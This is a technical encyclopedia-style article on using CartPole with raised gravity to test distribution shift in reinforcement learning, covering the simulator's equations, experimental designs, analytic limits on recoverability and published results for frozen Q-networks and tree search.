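# CartPole under increased gravity as a test of distribution shift in reinforcement learning

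## The CartPole task and how its gravity is changed

CartPole is a simulated task in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged to it from falling. It is a standard first exercise in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns from reward by trial and error. It has also become a low-compute way to test how a learned controller behaves when its environment changes. The experimenter trains the agent under Earth's gravity, 9.8 m/s², then raises gravity in the simulation and measures how long the pole stays up.

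Some researchers report that trained controllers fail under increased gravity, while others report that gravity hardly matters. Comparing these results requires knowing what the extra gravity changes in the simulation and which experiment the researchers ran, since at least three experiments share a name.

### The rules and where they come from

Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation page for the version now in general use, specifies that the agent receives four numbers at every step: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle from the vertical and the pole's angular velocity. The agent then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force of 10 newtons. It must push at every step, even when the pole is perfectly upright, so good control consists of rapidly alternating left and right pushes. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the agent makes 50 decisions a second.

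An attempt at the task, called an episode, begins with all four numbers drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. Angles are in radians, so the pole starts at most about 2.9 degrees off vertical. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the centre of the cart is more than 2.4 metres from the middle of the track, or when it reaches its time limit.

The reward is 1 for every step, including the last, so the return (the total reward of one episode) is the number of steps survived. The older version of the task, CartPole-v0, stops at 200 steps (4 simulated seconds) and has a pass mark of 195. The newer version, CartPole-v1, stops at 500 steps (10 seconds) and has a pass mark of 475. A score under raised gravity is hard to interpret without knowing the version, because a return of 200 is perfect in v0 but well below the pass mark in v1. The time limit also hides differences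 between good controllers. In v1, a controller that could balance the pole for an hour scores 500, the same as one that would drop it at step 501.

The task is much older than this software. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, used it to test a learning system made of two neuron-like units. Donald Michie and Roger Chambers had earlier built a program, BOXES, that learned a similar balancing problem. Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, described the task again with the same four variables, the same push of plus or minus 10 and the same limits of 12 degrees and 2.4 metres. The feedback was sparser then: −1 at the moment of failure and 0 at all other times. (Gymnasium still offers that scheme as an option, and under it the total reward no longer counts steps.)

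In Anderson's experiments, random pushing kept the pole up for about 12 steps on average, and a one-layer network reached about 16. A two-layer network averaged 120,000 steps by the end of its runs, without the time limit that modern versions place on an episode. Anderson also pointed out that, because the pole never leaves its narrow band around the vertical, a linear function of the four variables is enough to choose successful pushes, so a good controller for CartPole can be very simple. The paper left open how well a learned solution would transfer to related tasks, a question that Selfridge, Sutton and Barto had taken up in 1985 for the one-layer system. Raising gravity is one way to test such transfer.

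CartPole reached its current users through Gym, which OpenAI released in 2016. Gym is a free library that gives many tasks a common programming interface. The Farama Foundation now maintains its successor, Gymnasium. Gym's *Cart Pole* and the Gymnasium page have nearly the same text, and both cite the 1983 article as the source of their version. The physical constants have hardly changed since then. Anderson's C code from the late 1980s already has a gravity of 9.8, a cart of mass 1.0, a pole of mass 0.1 and a step of 0.02.

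### The equations of motion

The simulator turns the four numbers and the chosen push into the next four numbers by a short calculation. Facebook's *Source code for mtenv.envs.control.cartpole*, part of a library for training agents on families of related tasks, contains the same calculation as Gym, with a comment that credits a C program of Sutton's. Write $x$ for the cart's position and $\theta$ for the pole's angle, positive when the pole leans right. A dot marks a rate of change, so $\dot\theta$ is the angular velocity and $\ddot\theta$ the angular acceleration. The code first computes an intermediate quantity,

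$$A = \frac{F + m_p l\,\dot\theta^2 \sin\theta}{M},$$

and from it the two accelerations:

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - A\cos\theta}{l\left(\tfrac{4}{3} - \tfrac{m_p\cos^2\theta}{M}\right)}, \qquad \ddot x = A - \frac{m_p l\,\ddot\theta\cos\theta}{M}.$$

The constants are as follows. Imperial College London's *Why CartPole?*, a teaching demonstration, supplies the units that the code leaves out.

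| Symbol | Name in the code | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | `gravity` | 9.8 m/s² | gravitational acceleration |
| $m_c$ | `masscart` | 1.0 kg | mass of the cart |
| $m_p$ | `masspole` | 0.1 kg | mass of the pole |
| $M$ | `total_mass` | 1.1 kg | $m_c + m_p$, computed from the masses |
| $l$ | `length` | 0.5 m | half the pole's length |
| $m_p l$ | `polemass_length` | 0.05 kg·m | computed from mass and length |
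| $F$ | `force_mag` | 10 N | size of the push; the action sets its sign |
| $\tau$ | `tau` | 0.02 s | duration of one step |

The numerator of $\ddot\theta$ has two opposing terms. The term $g\sin\theta$ is gravity tipping the pole further in the direction it already leans. The term $-A\cos\theta$ is the effect of the cart accelerating underneath the pole, which swings the pole back if the push is toward the side of the lean. The denominator represents the pole's resistance to turning. The 4/3 comes from treating the pole as a uniform rod that pivots at one end, and the subtracted part accounts for the cart being free to move.

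The simulator then updates the state by Euler integration, the simplest integration method. It adds $\tau$ times the old velocity to each position and $\tau$ times the new acceleration to each velocity.

Florian (2007), in *Correct Equations for the Dynamics of the Cart-Pole System*, found errors in commonly used equations for the cart and pole, and a comment in Gym's code refers readers to that report. The equations above omit friction.

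### Changing gravity, and changing anything else

Gravity appears once, in the numerator of the formula for $\ddot\theta$. It affects the cart only indirectly, because $\ddot\theta$ enters the formula for $\ddot x$. The standard simulator stores `gravity` as a number when it creates the task and reads it again at every step. No other stored quantity depends on it, so one assignment, such as `env.unwrapped.gravity = 19.6`, is enough to double gravity from the next step on.

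The other constants are harder to change correctly because the simulator computes `total_mass` and `polemass_length` once, at the start, and then uses the stored results. If an experimenter doubles only `masspole`, the denominator of $\ddot\theta$ contains the new pole mass divided by the old total mass, while $A$ still contains the old product of mass and length. The resulting motion is not that of any real cart and pole. Changing only `length` also leaves that product out of date. Changing only `masscart` has no effect, because the step calculation uses the stored total mass and never reads `masscart`. The Facebook code avoids these errors by recomputing both derived quantities every time it sets the physical parameters.

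When Gymnasium creates a CartPole task, it returns the simulator inside several wrappers, which enforce the time limit and check for misuse. Writing `env.gravity = 19.6` instead of `env.unwrapped.gravity = 19.6` sets a new attribute on the outermost wrapper and leaves the simulator's gravity at 9.8. No error message appears, and higher gravity will seem to have no effect on a trained controller. If an experiment finds no effect, its code is worth checking for this mistake.

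The Facebook library goes further and varies the physics by design. For each version of the task, it draws five numbers between −1 and 1 and uses them to set the physical parameters, which researchers call the context. The first sets gravity to 9.8 plus five times the number drawn, so gravity ranges from 4.8 to 14.8 m/s², well below the 19.6 m/s² of doubled gravity. The other four set the mass of the cart, the mass of the pole, the pole's length and the strength of the push.

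### Policies and the algorithms that learn them

Reinforcement learning describes a task like CartPole as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ and reward $r$ given the current state $s$ and action $a$. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. CartPole is an easy case because, at a fixed gravity, the four observed numbers are the whole state, and together with the push they determine the next state, so only the starting state is random.

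A policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The goal is to learn a policy with the highest expected return. During training, most algorithms use a discounted return, in which a reward $k$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Reported CartPole scores are undiscounted step counts.

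Four algorithms recur in the gravity experiments and the work around them:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to predict the return that will follow each action, learns repeatedly from a stored memory of past steps, and picks the action with the highest prediction.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains one network to act and another to predict returns, and makes an action more likely when the outcome beat the prediction.
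- PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses the same pair of networks but restricts how far any single update can move the policy.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) learns from stored steps, as DQN does, and rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied as well as for a high return.

SAC in its original form outputs continuous actions, so using it on CartPole requires either a modified algorithm or a cart whose push can vary in strength. *Cart Pole Control*, the 2023 International Planning Competition's version of the task, includes such a cart.

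With any of these algorithms, training at a single gravity produces a network whose inputs are the four observed numbers, which do not include gravity. Anything the policy has learned about gravity is therefore in the trained weights.

### Why a gravity change is a dynamics shift

A distribution shift is, loosely, any mismatch between the conditions under which a system learned and those under which it operates. The phrase covers a great deal, and Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people use it inconsistently. Their remedy is to take a single step of interaction and split its probability into five factors:

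$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s').$$

Here $o$ is the observation. The factors correspond to an episode's starting state, how a state produces an observation, how the policy's choice becomes an action, how the environment moves to its next state, and how it assigns reward. A shift occurs when the mechanism behind at least one factor changes.

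Raising gravity changes only the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$. The random starting positions stay as they were, the agent still receives the same four numbers unaltered, the same network turns them into the same pushes, and each step still earns a reward of 1. This makes gravity a clean example of a dynamics shift, in which the same state and action lead to a different next state while the reward rule stays the same.

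Doubling gravity from 9.8 to 19.6 changes a single step only slightly. Suppose the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right, the pole and cart are both at rest, and the cart is pushed right. By the formulas above, the pole's angular velocity at the next step is −0.2765 radians per second at the lower gravity and −0.2607 at the higher, where the minus sign means the pole is swinging back toward the vertical. The cart's velocity is 0.1944 metres per second at the lower gravity and 0.1937 at the higher. The new angle is 0.05 in both cases because Euler integration updates the angle with the old velocity, so the angles first differ one step later. Whether these small differences add up to a much harder task depends on how far the pole leans and how much spare force the cart has.

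A controller that fares worse under higher gravity will also pass through different states, with more frequent steep leans and faster swings, and will collect less reward. Wibowo and colleagues classify such differences as consequences of the shift. Someone looking only at the recorded data could easily conclude that the starting positions or the rewards had changed, when the experimenter had changed only gravity.

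### Hidden, but not undetectable

The standard observation does not include the value of $g$. If the pole is at rest and leaning 3 degrees, the agent receives the same four numbers under Earth's gravity as under stronger gravity. When gravity can vary, those numbers are no longer the whole state, so the problem becomes partially observable.

Two successive observations are another matter. The simulator adds no noise, so an agent that knows the other constants can rearrange the formula for the pole's acceleration and solve for gravity:

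$$g = \frac{1}{\sin\theta}\left[\, l\left(\tfrac{4}{3} - \tfrac{m_p\cos^2\theta}{M}\right)\frac{\dot\theta' - \dot\theta}{\tau} + A\cos\theta \right],$$

where $\dot\theta'$ is the angular velocity one step later. A single step is enough, up to rounding error. The exception is a pole that stands exactly upright: there $\sin\theta$ is zero, gravity exerts no turning effect, and the step carries no information about it.

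A change in gravity is harder to identify when the agent is unsure of other constants too, because a shorter pole also falls faster. For small angles and slow swings, the pole's acceleration is approximately $a\theta - bF$, with $a = g/(lc)$ and $b = 1/(Mlc)$, where $c$ is the bracketed term in the denominator and depends only on the masses. The agent can still distinguish the two changes, because higher gravity raises only $a$, while a shorter pole raises both $a$ and $b$. It can estimate the two coefficients separately from steps taken at different angles and with pushes in both directions.

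Information about gravity is therefore available, but an ordinary CartPole policy cannot use it, because the usual network receives only the current four numbers and keeps no record of the previous four. To infer gravity, an agent needs some memory or a window of recent observations and actions. It also needs a reason to learn how to use them, which training at one fixed gravity does not provide.

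The designer of an experiment can also remove the problem by giving the agent the physical parameters. The Facebook code returns them in a separate field from the observation, so the experimenter decides whether the agent gets them. The International Planning Competition made gravity a named constant that a competitor's program could read from the interface. A program that can read $g$ and calculate with it faces a much easier test than a network that must act without being given $g$, so comparing their scores would be a mistake.

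### Three experiments under one name

"CartPole with increased gravity" can describe quite different procedures. The taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues helps distinguish them because it classifies changes by when they happen as well as by which factor changed. They call the timing the interaction regime.

In the most common design, the agent learns at a gravity of 9.8, the experimenter stops all learning, and the finished policy then plays a number of episodes at a higher gravity. A policy that receives no updates after the shift is called a frozen policy. The training gravity is the one the agent learned under, and the test gravity is the one it is scored under. Wibowo and colleagues place this design in the out-of-distribution (OOD) regime, where the change falls between training and evaluation. The experiment tests whether a policy learned at one gravity works at another. It does not measure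 whether the agent could have learned to do better with further training.

Alternatively, the experimenter raises gravity partway through training, lets learning continue, and compares performance before and after the change. In this non-stationary regime, the score depends on both how far performance initially drops and how quickly it recovers, and an algorithm can do well on one and badly on the other. Details of the algorithm that are irrelevant to a frozen policy also affect the score. For instance, DQN and SAC learn from stored steps, most of which will come from the old gravity setting for some time after the change. Wibowo and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a grid world without gravity, where DQN, A2C and PPO kept learning after a change at episode 250.

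The taxonomy also has a combined regime for cases where both relations hold, such as an agent trained at one gravity and tested while gravity drifts. Some agents keep their weights fixed at test time but carry a memory of recent steps, which they use to adjust their behaviour. Wibowo and colleagues count this as adaptation, but still place it in the OOD regime if the change came between training and evaluation. "Frozen" describes the weights, and a frozen policy with a memory may respond to new gravity in a way that a memoryless one cannot.

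Finally, a researcher may discard the old policy and train a new one from scratch at the higher gravity. This measures how hard the task is to learn at that gravity. People do report it as a test of robustness, but that is hard to justify because the new agent is trained and tested at the same gravity. No shift has taken place, so the design falls outside the taxonomy.

A policy trained from scratch at the higher gravity is therefore a useful baseline for the other two designs. Suppose a frozen policy falls from 500 steps to 300 when gravity rises. If the newly trained policy reaches 500, a higher score was possible than the frozen policy achieved. If the new policy also stops at 300, the drop may be due to the task itself, although the new training run could have missed a better controller. The new policy's score is therefore a lower bound on the best achievable return, which is the score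 of the best possible controller at that gravity.

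## How much harder higher gravity makes the task

Training a new policy at a given gravity gives a lower bound on the best achievable score, and the equations of motion can give an upper bound. The figures below are original calculations from the simulator's equations and default constants, using standard results from control theory. They suggest that the best possible controller can save the pole from every standard starting state until gravity reaches about 171 m/s², more than 17 times Earth's, although its room for error starts to shrink long before that.

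### How fast the pole falls

Near the vertical, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$, $\cos\theta$ is almost 1, and the term containing the squared angular velocity is negligible. When the push is to the right, the pole's acceleration is then approximately

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\theta - F/M}{D}, \qquad D = l\left(\tfrac{4}{3} - \tfrac{m_p}{M}\right) \approx 0.621 \text{ m}.$$

Here $F/M$ is 10/1.1, or about 9.09 m/s². A push to the left reverses its sign. Neither $D$ nor $F/M$ depends on gravity.

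Without any push, the equation reduces to $\ddot\theta = (g/D)\,\theta$. Its solutions combine a part that grows as $e^{\lambda t}$ with a part that dies away as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where

$$\lambda = \sqrt{g/D}.$$

The growth rate $\lambda$ measures how quickly the pole falls. At 9.8 m/s² it is about 4.0 per second, so a lean grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) in a quarter of a second, or 12.6 time steps. At 98 m/s², $\lambda$ is 12.6 per second and the same growth takes four steps. Ten times the gravity makes the pole fall only about 3.2 times as fast because $\lambda$ is proportional to the square root of gravity.

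*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) gives a formula for the growth rate of a stick balanced on a moving hand, treating the uniform stick as an equivalent point mass. For CartPole's constants, this conversion gives an effective cart mass of 1.025 kg, an effective pole mass of 0.075 kg and an effective pole length of 0.667 m. With these values, the formula gives exactly the same $\lambda$. The growth rate depends partly on how the pole's mass is distributed. Green's *Equations of Motion for the Cart and Pole Control Task* keeps the pole's rotational inertia as a separate term in the derivation. Without that term, as if all the mass sat at the pole's midpoint, the 4/3 becomes 1 and the growth rate under Earth's gravity rises to 4.6.

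### Which leans the cart can still correct

Whether a push can save the pole depends on both its angle and its swing. A pole leaning 5 degrees and swinging back toward the vertical is in less danger than one leaning 3 degrees and swinging outward. One number combines the two:

$$s = \theta + \frac{\dot\theta}{\lambda}.$$

Robotics has a similar quantity for walking machines, which *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments* (2026) calls the divergent component of motion. If $s$ is zero, the pole has just enough return swing to coast to the vertical and stop there. Substituting the equation for $\ddot\theta$ gives the rate at which $s$ changes:

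$$\dot s = \lambda\left(s - \frac{u}{g}\right), \qquad u = \pm\frac{F}{M}.$$

If $s$ is larger than $(F/M)/g$, the bracket is positive for either push, so $s$ keeps growing and the pole is lost. If $s$ is smaller, a push toward the side of the lean brings it down. The same holds on the other side, so a state is recoverable only if

$$\left|\theta + \frac{\dot\theta}{\lambda}\right| < \frac{F/M}{g} = \frac{9.09}{g}.$$

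The states that satisfy this condition form the recoverable range. For a pole at rest, the right-hand side is the largest lean, in radians, that the cart can correct. This limit is inversely proportional to gravity, so it shrinks much faster than the growth rate rises.

| Gravity (m/s²) | $\lambda$ (per second) | $1/\lambda$ in steps | Largest recoverable angle at rest | Worst start, as a share of the range | Pushes in one direction that lose an upright pole |
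|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 4.0 | 12.6 | 53.2° | 7% | 10 |
| 20 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 26.0° | 13% | 7 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 10.4° | 31% | 5 |
| 98 | 12.6 | 4.0 | 5.3° | 58% | 4 |
| 200 | 17.9 | 2.8 | 2.6° | 116% | 3 |
| 500 | 28.4 | 1.8 | 1.0° | 285% | 2 |

In the worst start, the pole leans 0.05 radians and swings outward at 0.05 radians per second, the largest values the simulator draws. The last column shows how many pushes in the same direction put a pole beyond recovery if it starts upright and at rest. At 9.8 m/s² this count has no practical effect, because the pole passes the 12-degree limit on the ninth push and the episode ends.

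*A Globally Stabilising Controller under Saturated Input for Linear Planar Systems*, by Favez, Mullhaupt and colleagues, studies the general form of this problem: a system with one growing and one decaying component, and a control of limited strength. The recoverable states again form a strip that depends only on the growing component. A controller that responds strongly enough to that component alone can recover every state in the strip, but has the drawback that the decaying component settles at its own pace. Ordinary linear feedback on both components may not recover every state. In one of the paper's simulations, it loses a state that three other controllers bring back to rest.

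For CartPole, the simple rule of pushing right when $s$ is positive and left when it is negative therefore covers the pole's whole recoverable range. The rule depends on gravity because it weights the angular velocity by $1/\lambda$, which is 0.25 at 9.8 m/s² and 0.08 at 98 m/s².

Researchers on human balance apply the same test to a standing body, with the edges of the foot as the limits. *Characterization of Human Balance through a Reinforcement Learning-based Muscle Controller* shows these limits as two parallel lines on a plot of velocity against position, with a slope equal to minus the growth rate. A person or a walking robot outside those lines can still take a step. *HULK* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, notes that crossing the limit of the current foothold does not by itself imply a fall. The cart has no such option, because it is already using its push, which has a fixed size.

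### The same tilted pole at two gravities

If a pole at rest leans 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) to the right, pushing the cart to the right under gravity of 9.8 m/s² gives the pole an angular acceleration of (0.98 − 9.09)/0.621, or about −13.1 radians per second squared. At 50 m/s², the same push gives (5 − 9.09)/0.621, or about −6.6, because gravity cancels more than half of its effect. The table continues the calculation with the simulator's update rule until $s$ becomes negative, when the pole is swinging back fast enough to reach the vertical.

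| Pushes to the right | $\theta$ at 9.8 | $\dot\theta$ at 9.8 | $s$ at 9.8 | $\theta$ at 50 | $\dot\theta$ at 50 | $s$ at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.100 | −0.261 | 0.034 | 0.100 | −0.132 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.095 | −0.522 | −0.037 | 0.097 | −0.263 | 0.068 |
| 3 | | | | 0.092 | −0.399 | 0.048 |
| 4 | | | | 0.084 | −0.544 | 0.023 |
| 5 | | | | 0.073 | −0.701 | −0.005 |

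The controller succeeds with two pushes at Earth's gravity and five at the higher gravity. It survives the same number of steps in both cases, so the step count alone does not show this difference.

If the controller's first two pushes are in the wrong direction at 9.8 m/s², correct pushes from then on limit the lean to about 7.4 degrees and bring the pole back. At 50 m/s², the same mistake raises $s$ to 0.210, beyond the recoverable limit of 0.182, and the pole will pass 12 degrees about eight steps later whatever the controller does. A policy that occasionally chooses badly can therefore score 500 at 9.8 m/s² and fail at 50 m/s², although a perfect policy would score 500 at both.

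### Whether 50 decisions a second are enough

The recoverable range assumes that the push can change direction at any moment. *State-Space Characterization of Balance Capabilities in Biped Systems with Segmented Feet* makes the corresponding point about standing: being inside the limits is necessary for balance, but the body must also shift its pressure on the ground quickly enough. CartPole's controller must hold each push for 0.02 seconds. In the simulator's update rule, $s$ changes over one step to

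$$s' = (1 + \lambda\tau)\,s - \lambda\tau\,\frac{u}{g}.$$

The edge of the recoverable range does not change, but the agent can now overshoot. It cannot choose to do nothing, so even a pole with $s = 0$ receives a push, which moves $s$ by a fraction $\lambda\tau$ of the distance to the edge. That fraction is 8% at 9.8 m/s² and 25% at 98. Two actions can contain the growth as long as $1 + \lambda\tau \le 2$, meaning the fraction is at most 1. With $\tau = 0.02$, this holds up to a gravity of $D/\tau^2$, about 1,550 m/s². At that gravity, the recoverable angle is a third of a degree and nearly nine in ten starts are already unrecoverable. The limited strength of the push therefore becomes an obstacle well before the length of the time step does.

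A short stick is hard to balance by hand because human reactions are slow and the stick falls quickly, for the same reason that a pole does under high gravity. Stein (2003), in a lecture to control engineers, describes balancing a long stick with ease and finding a very short one impossible. Leong and Doyle show that a reaction delay forces any controller to amplify measurement errors, in the worst case by a factor of at least $e$ raised to the power of delay times growth rate. For a person with a typical delay of 0.3 seconds balancing CartPole's pole, that minimum is about 3.3 at Earth's gravity and 43 at ten times Earth's. The standard simulator has no delay and no measurement noise, so the bound does not limit controllers there.

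Stein also offers a rule of thumb that a real machine's control loop should be dependable at frequencies up to at least ten times the growth rate. The lecture's example is the X-29, a research aircraft with a growth rate of up to 6 per second, about the same as CartPole's at 22 m/s². Its computer updated the controls 80 times a second, which Stein considers good for signals up to 30 to 40 radians per second. By the same ratio, CartPole's 50 decisions a second would be good for about 19 to 25 radians per second. Even the default task, with a growth rate of 4.0 per second, would need 40, so it has too little margin for real hardware. It is easy in simulation because the simulator is exact, so results at high gravity are weak evidence of how a physical cart with the same parameters would perform.

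### Gravity compared with pole length and push strength

Higher gravity makes the pole fall faster and makes the push weaker relative to the fall. Other changes to the simulator separate these effects.

| Change from the default | $\lambda$ (per second) | Largest recoverable angle at rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 53.2° |
| Gravity doubled | 5.6 | 26.6° |
| Pole half as long, same mass | 5.6 | 53.2° |
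| Push half as strong | 4.0 | 26.6° |
| Cart twice as heavy | 3.9 | 27.8° |

A shorter pole gives the controller less time to react but doesn't change the range of angles from which it can recover. A weaker push narrows that range and leaves the time unchanged, and a heavier cart has nearly the same effect as a weaker push. Doubling gravity affects the pole exactly as halving both its length and the push would. This holds in the full equations as well as in the small-angle version, provided that the track and the cart's starting position and speed shrink in the same proportion. CartPole at 98 m/s² is therefore the same as balancing a 10-centimetre pole under Earth's gravity with a 1-newton push, on a track that ends 24 centimetres from its middle.

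Researchers who report that a policy is robust to "changed physics" should therefore say which constant changed and in which direction. In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) vary CartPole's gravity and cart mass, and in a separate task add pushes of 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual strength. In their example of a gravity shift, gravity falls from 9.8 to 5, which slows the growth rate to 2.8 and makes the pole easier to balance. The stronger push also helps, since it widens the recoverable range by half. An agent may still have to adjust to either change, even though both make the task physically easier.

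### What the linear model omits

For a pole at rest, the full equations replace the small-angle condition $\theta < 9.09/g$ with $\tan\theta < 9.09/g$. At 9.8 m/s², this lowers the largest recoverable angle from 53 to 43 degrees, which doesn't matter because the episode ends at 12 degrees. At 50 m/s², it lowers the angle only from 10.4 to 10.3 degrees. For moving poles, the exact range has to be computed numerically. *Finding Control Invariant Sets via Lipschitz Constants of Linear Programs* (2024) does this for a pendulum with a motor of limited strength at its pivot, by dividing the possible states into a grid and computing which of them the motor can keep safe. Applying the same method to CartPole would require a four-dimensional grid, to include the cart.

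Ignoring the cart is the more serious omission. Catching a leaning pole leaves the cart moving, and without friction it keeps moving. From the worst start at 9.8 m/s², the quickest catch adds about 0.16 metres per second to the cart's speed. Even if the cart also began at its largest starting speed, it would take 11 seconds to run off the track, which is longer than the 10 seconds of a CartPole-v1 episode. At 98 m/s² the catch adds about 0.63 metres per second, and the cart leaves the track in under 4 seconds, before step 200. A policy that responds only to the pole can therefore last a full episode at Earth's gravity but fail at the higher gravity without ever dropping the pole.

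To slow the cart, the controller has to let the pole lean the other way for a moment, which uses up part of the recoverable range that balancing also needs. Higher gravity narrows that range and makes steering more necessary. Even at 98 m/s², though, either push is safe for the pole in the middle 60% of the range, so the controller still has room to steer the cart. Small biases also add up over long episodes, because if the pole leans slightly to the right on average, the cart must accelerate to the right on average to stay under it. Raising the time limit beyond 500 steps would reveal drift that goes unnoticed in the standard task.

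### Three zones of difficulty

Up to a gravity of about 43 m/s², the task is easily solvable. The cart can correct any lean within the 12-degree limit if the pole is at rest. A pole swinging outward fast enough can be unrecoverable inside that limit, but only after several mistakes. At 20 m/s², an upright pole becomes unrecoverable after seven pushes in the same direction, when it leans about 7 degrees. Doubled gravity, 19.6 m/s², is well within this range.

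Between about 43 and 171 m/s², the task is still solvable, but the margin for error shrinks as gravity increases. Every standard start is recoverable, but a pole at rest inside the 12-degree limit can now be beyond recovery, and it takes fewer bad pushes to make a pole unrecoverable. At 50 m/s², the worst start takes up 31% of the recoverable range, which still leaves a fair margin, but at 150 m/s² it takes up 88%.

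Above about 171 m/s², some episodes begin in states from which no sequence of pushes can keep the pole from falling. This threshold depends on the range of starting values, which Gymnasium lets the user widen. Doubling the range to ±0.1 lowers the threshold to about 84 m/s².

The zones set a ceiling on average return. In CartPole-v1 the pole's dynamics allow the full 500 steps up to 171 m/s². The ceiling drops below the pass mark of 475 at around 192 m/s². At 200 m/s², 9% of starts are unrecoverable and last perhaps 17 steps each, so no controller can average more than about 456. At 500 m/s² only 36% of starts are recoverable, and the ceiling is about 187. These are upper bounds because they ignore the track limits. An average of 450 is therefore close to the best possible at 200 m/s², but a frozen policy with that average at 50 m/s² is losing episodes that a better controller could have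 saved.

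## The case that higher gravity exposes brittle policies

A policy can score perfectly at 9.8 m/s² and still come close to dropping the pole many times. The reward is the same whether the pole stands upright or leans 11 degrees, so training does not favour policies with a wider margin. Researchers who use raised gravity to test for brittleness argue from this that ordinary training produces a policy fitted to one set of dynamics. Higher gravity exposes this because it leaves less time to correct a lean and narrows the range of leans that can be corrected.

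With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, if the pole never falls. Near the vertical at 9.8 m/s², the controller can recover after either push, so the exact optimal value is 100 for both. A DQN's choice between them therefore depends on small errors in its value estimates. These errors are harmless at 9.8 m/s², but they can end the episode at a gravity where the controller cannot recover from one of the pushes.

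### Scores at four gravities

The main evidence comes from *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and Dubey, 2022), a paper from a group at Vanderbilt University. The group trained a double deep Q-network, a version of DQN that overestimates returns less, for 300,000 steps at the default gravity of 9.8 m/s². They then lengthened episodes from 500 to 2,500 steps (50 simulated seconds), froze the network and raised gravity. The network scored the maximum of 2,500 at the default gravity, averaged less than that at 30 m/s² and averaged close to zero at 50 m/s².

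In *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment at 20, 50 and 500 m/s². They compared the frozen network with Monte Carlo tree search, which plans each push by trying sequences of pushes in a simulator, extending the promising ones and averaging the returns that follow each possible first push. They also tested AlphaZero, a game-playing method that guides such a search with a neural network, here trained at 9.8 m/s².

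| Gravity (m/s²) | Frozen network | Tree search alone | AlphaZero | Network and search combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 2,500 | 846 ± 43 | 2,403 ± 36 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 918 ± 47 | 2,279 ± 53 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 22.1 ± 0.7 | 779 ± 45 | 1,920 ± 79 | 2,500 |
| 500 | 7.1 ± 0.1 | 112 ± 18 | 626 ± 80 | 955 ± 90 |

Doubling gravity cost the frozen network nothing. At about five times the training gravity, it dropped the pole in less than half a second.

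The combined method chooses the push $a$ that maximises

$$\alpha\, Q(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\, \bar G(s,a),$$

where $Q$ is the frozen network's estimate and $\bar G$ is the average return from the search. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the frozen network alone, and with $\alpha = 0$ it is the search alone. In the 2024 experiments the program combines the two estimates only after the search has finished. In the 2022 version the weighting steered the search itself: at each branching point, the program followed the push with the highest value of

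$$\alpha\, Q + (1-\alpha)\, \bar G + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_p}{n_j}}.$$

Here $n_p$ counts visits to the branching point and $n_j$ counts visits to the state that the push leads to, so the last term favours pushes that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly. With $\alpha = 0.75$, this version reached 2,500 at a gravity of 30 with at most 50 search iterations per push.

The best weight depends on how much gravity has changed. Pettet and colleagues found that weights above 0.5 usually worked best after small changes, while relying more on the search worked better after large ones. They propose running short trial searches with several weights and keeping the best one, a process that took about 80 seconds.

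The search's simulator already runs at the new gravity, so the search has information that the frozen network lacks. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software toolkit from the same university, accordingly lists the 2024 work among studies where the agent learns both that a change has happened and what it is. The difference between 22 and 2,500 steps therefore does not measure how robust the two methods are when neither has the new value of $g$.

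Pettet and colleagues partly address this by adding random error to the gravity in the simulator used for search, with standard deviations of up to 10 m/s². At a true gravity of 500 m/s², the combined method still beat AlphaZero in most settings. But a standard deviation of 10 is only 2% of 500, so this is a mild test of planning with the wrong gravity.

The combined score at 50 m/s² also suggests that the frozen network's estimates still carried information about which push was better, because adding them to a search that averaged 779 steps produced a perfect score. A network can choose the better push at most steps and still drop the pole within half a second.

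### How a frozen policy can fail

Both papers report returns before and after the change in gravity, but not the states the pole passed through. The account of what happens in between is therefore an inference from the simulator's equations and from how Q-networks learn.

A brittle policy probably starts to fail by correcting the pole's lean too late. Suppose an upright pole at rest receives five pushes in the same direction. It then leans 3.4 degrees at either gravity, and swings outward at 1.48 radians per second at 9.8 m/s² and 1.56 at 50 m/s², so the observations barely differ. Correct pushes from then on stop the lean at about 9 degrees at the lower gravity, but at the higher gravity the pole is already beyond recovery and passes 12 degrees seven steps later.

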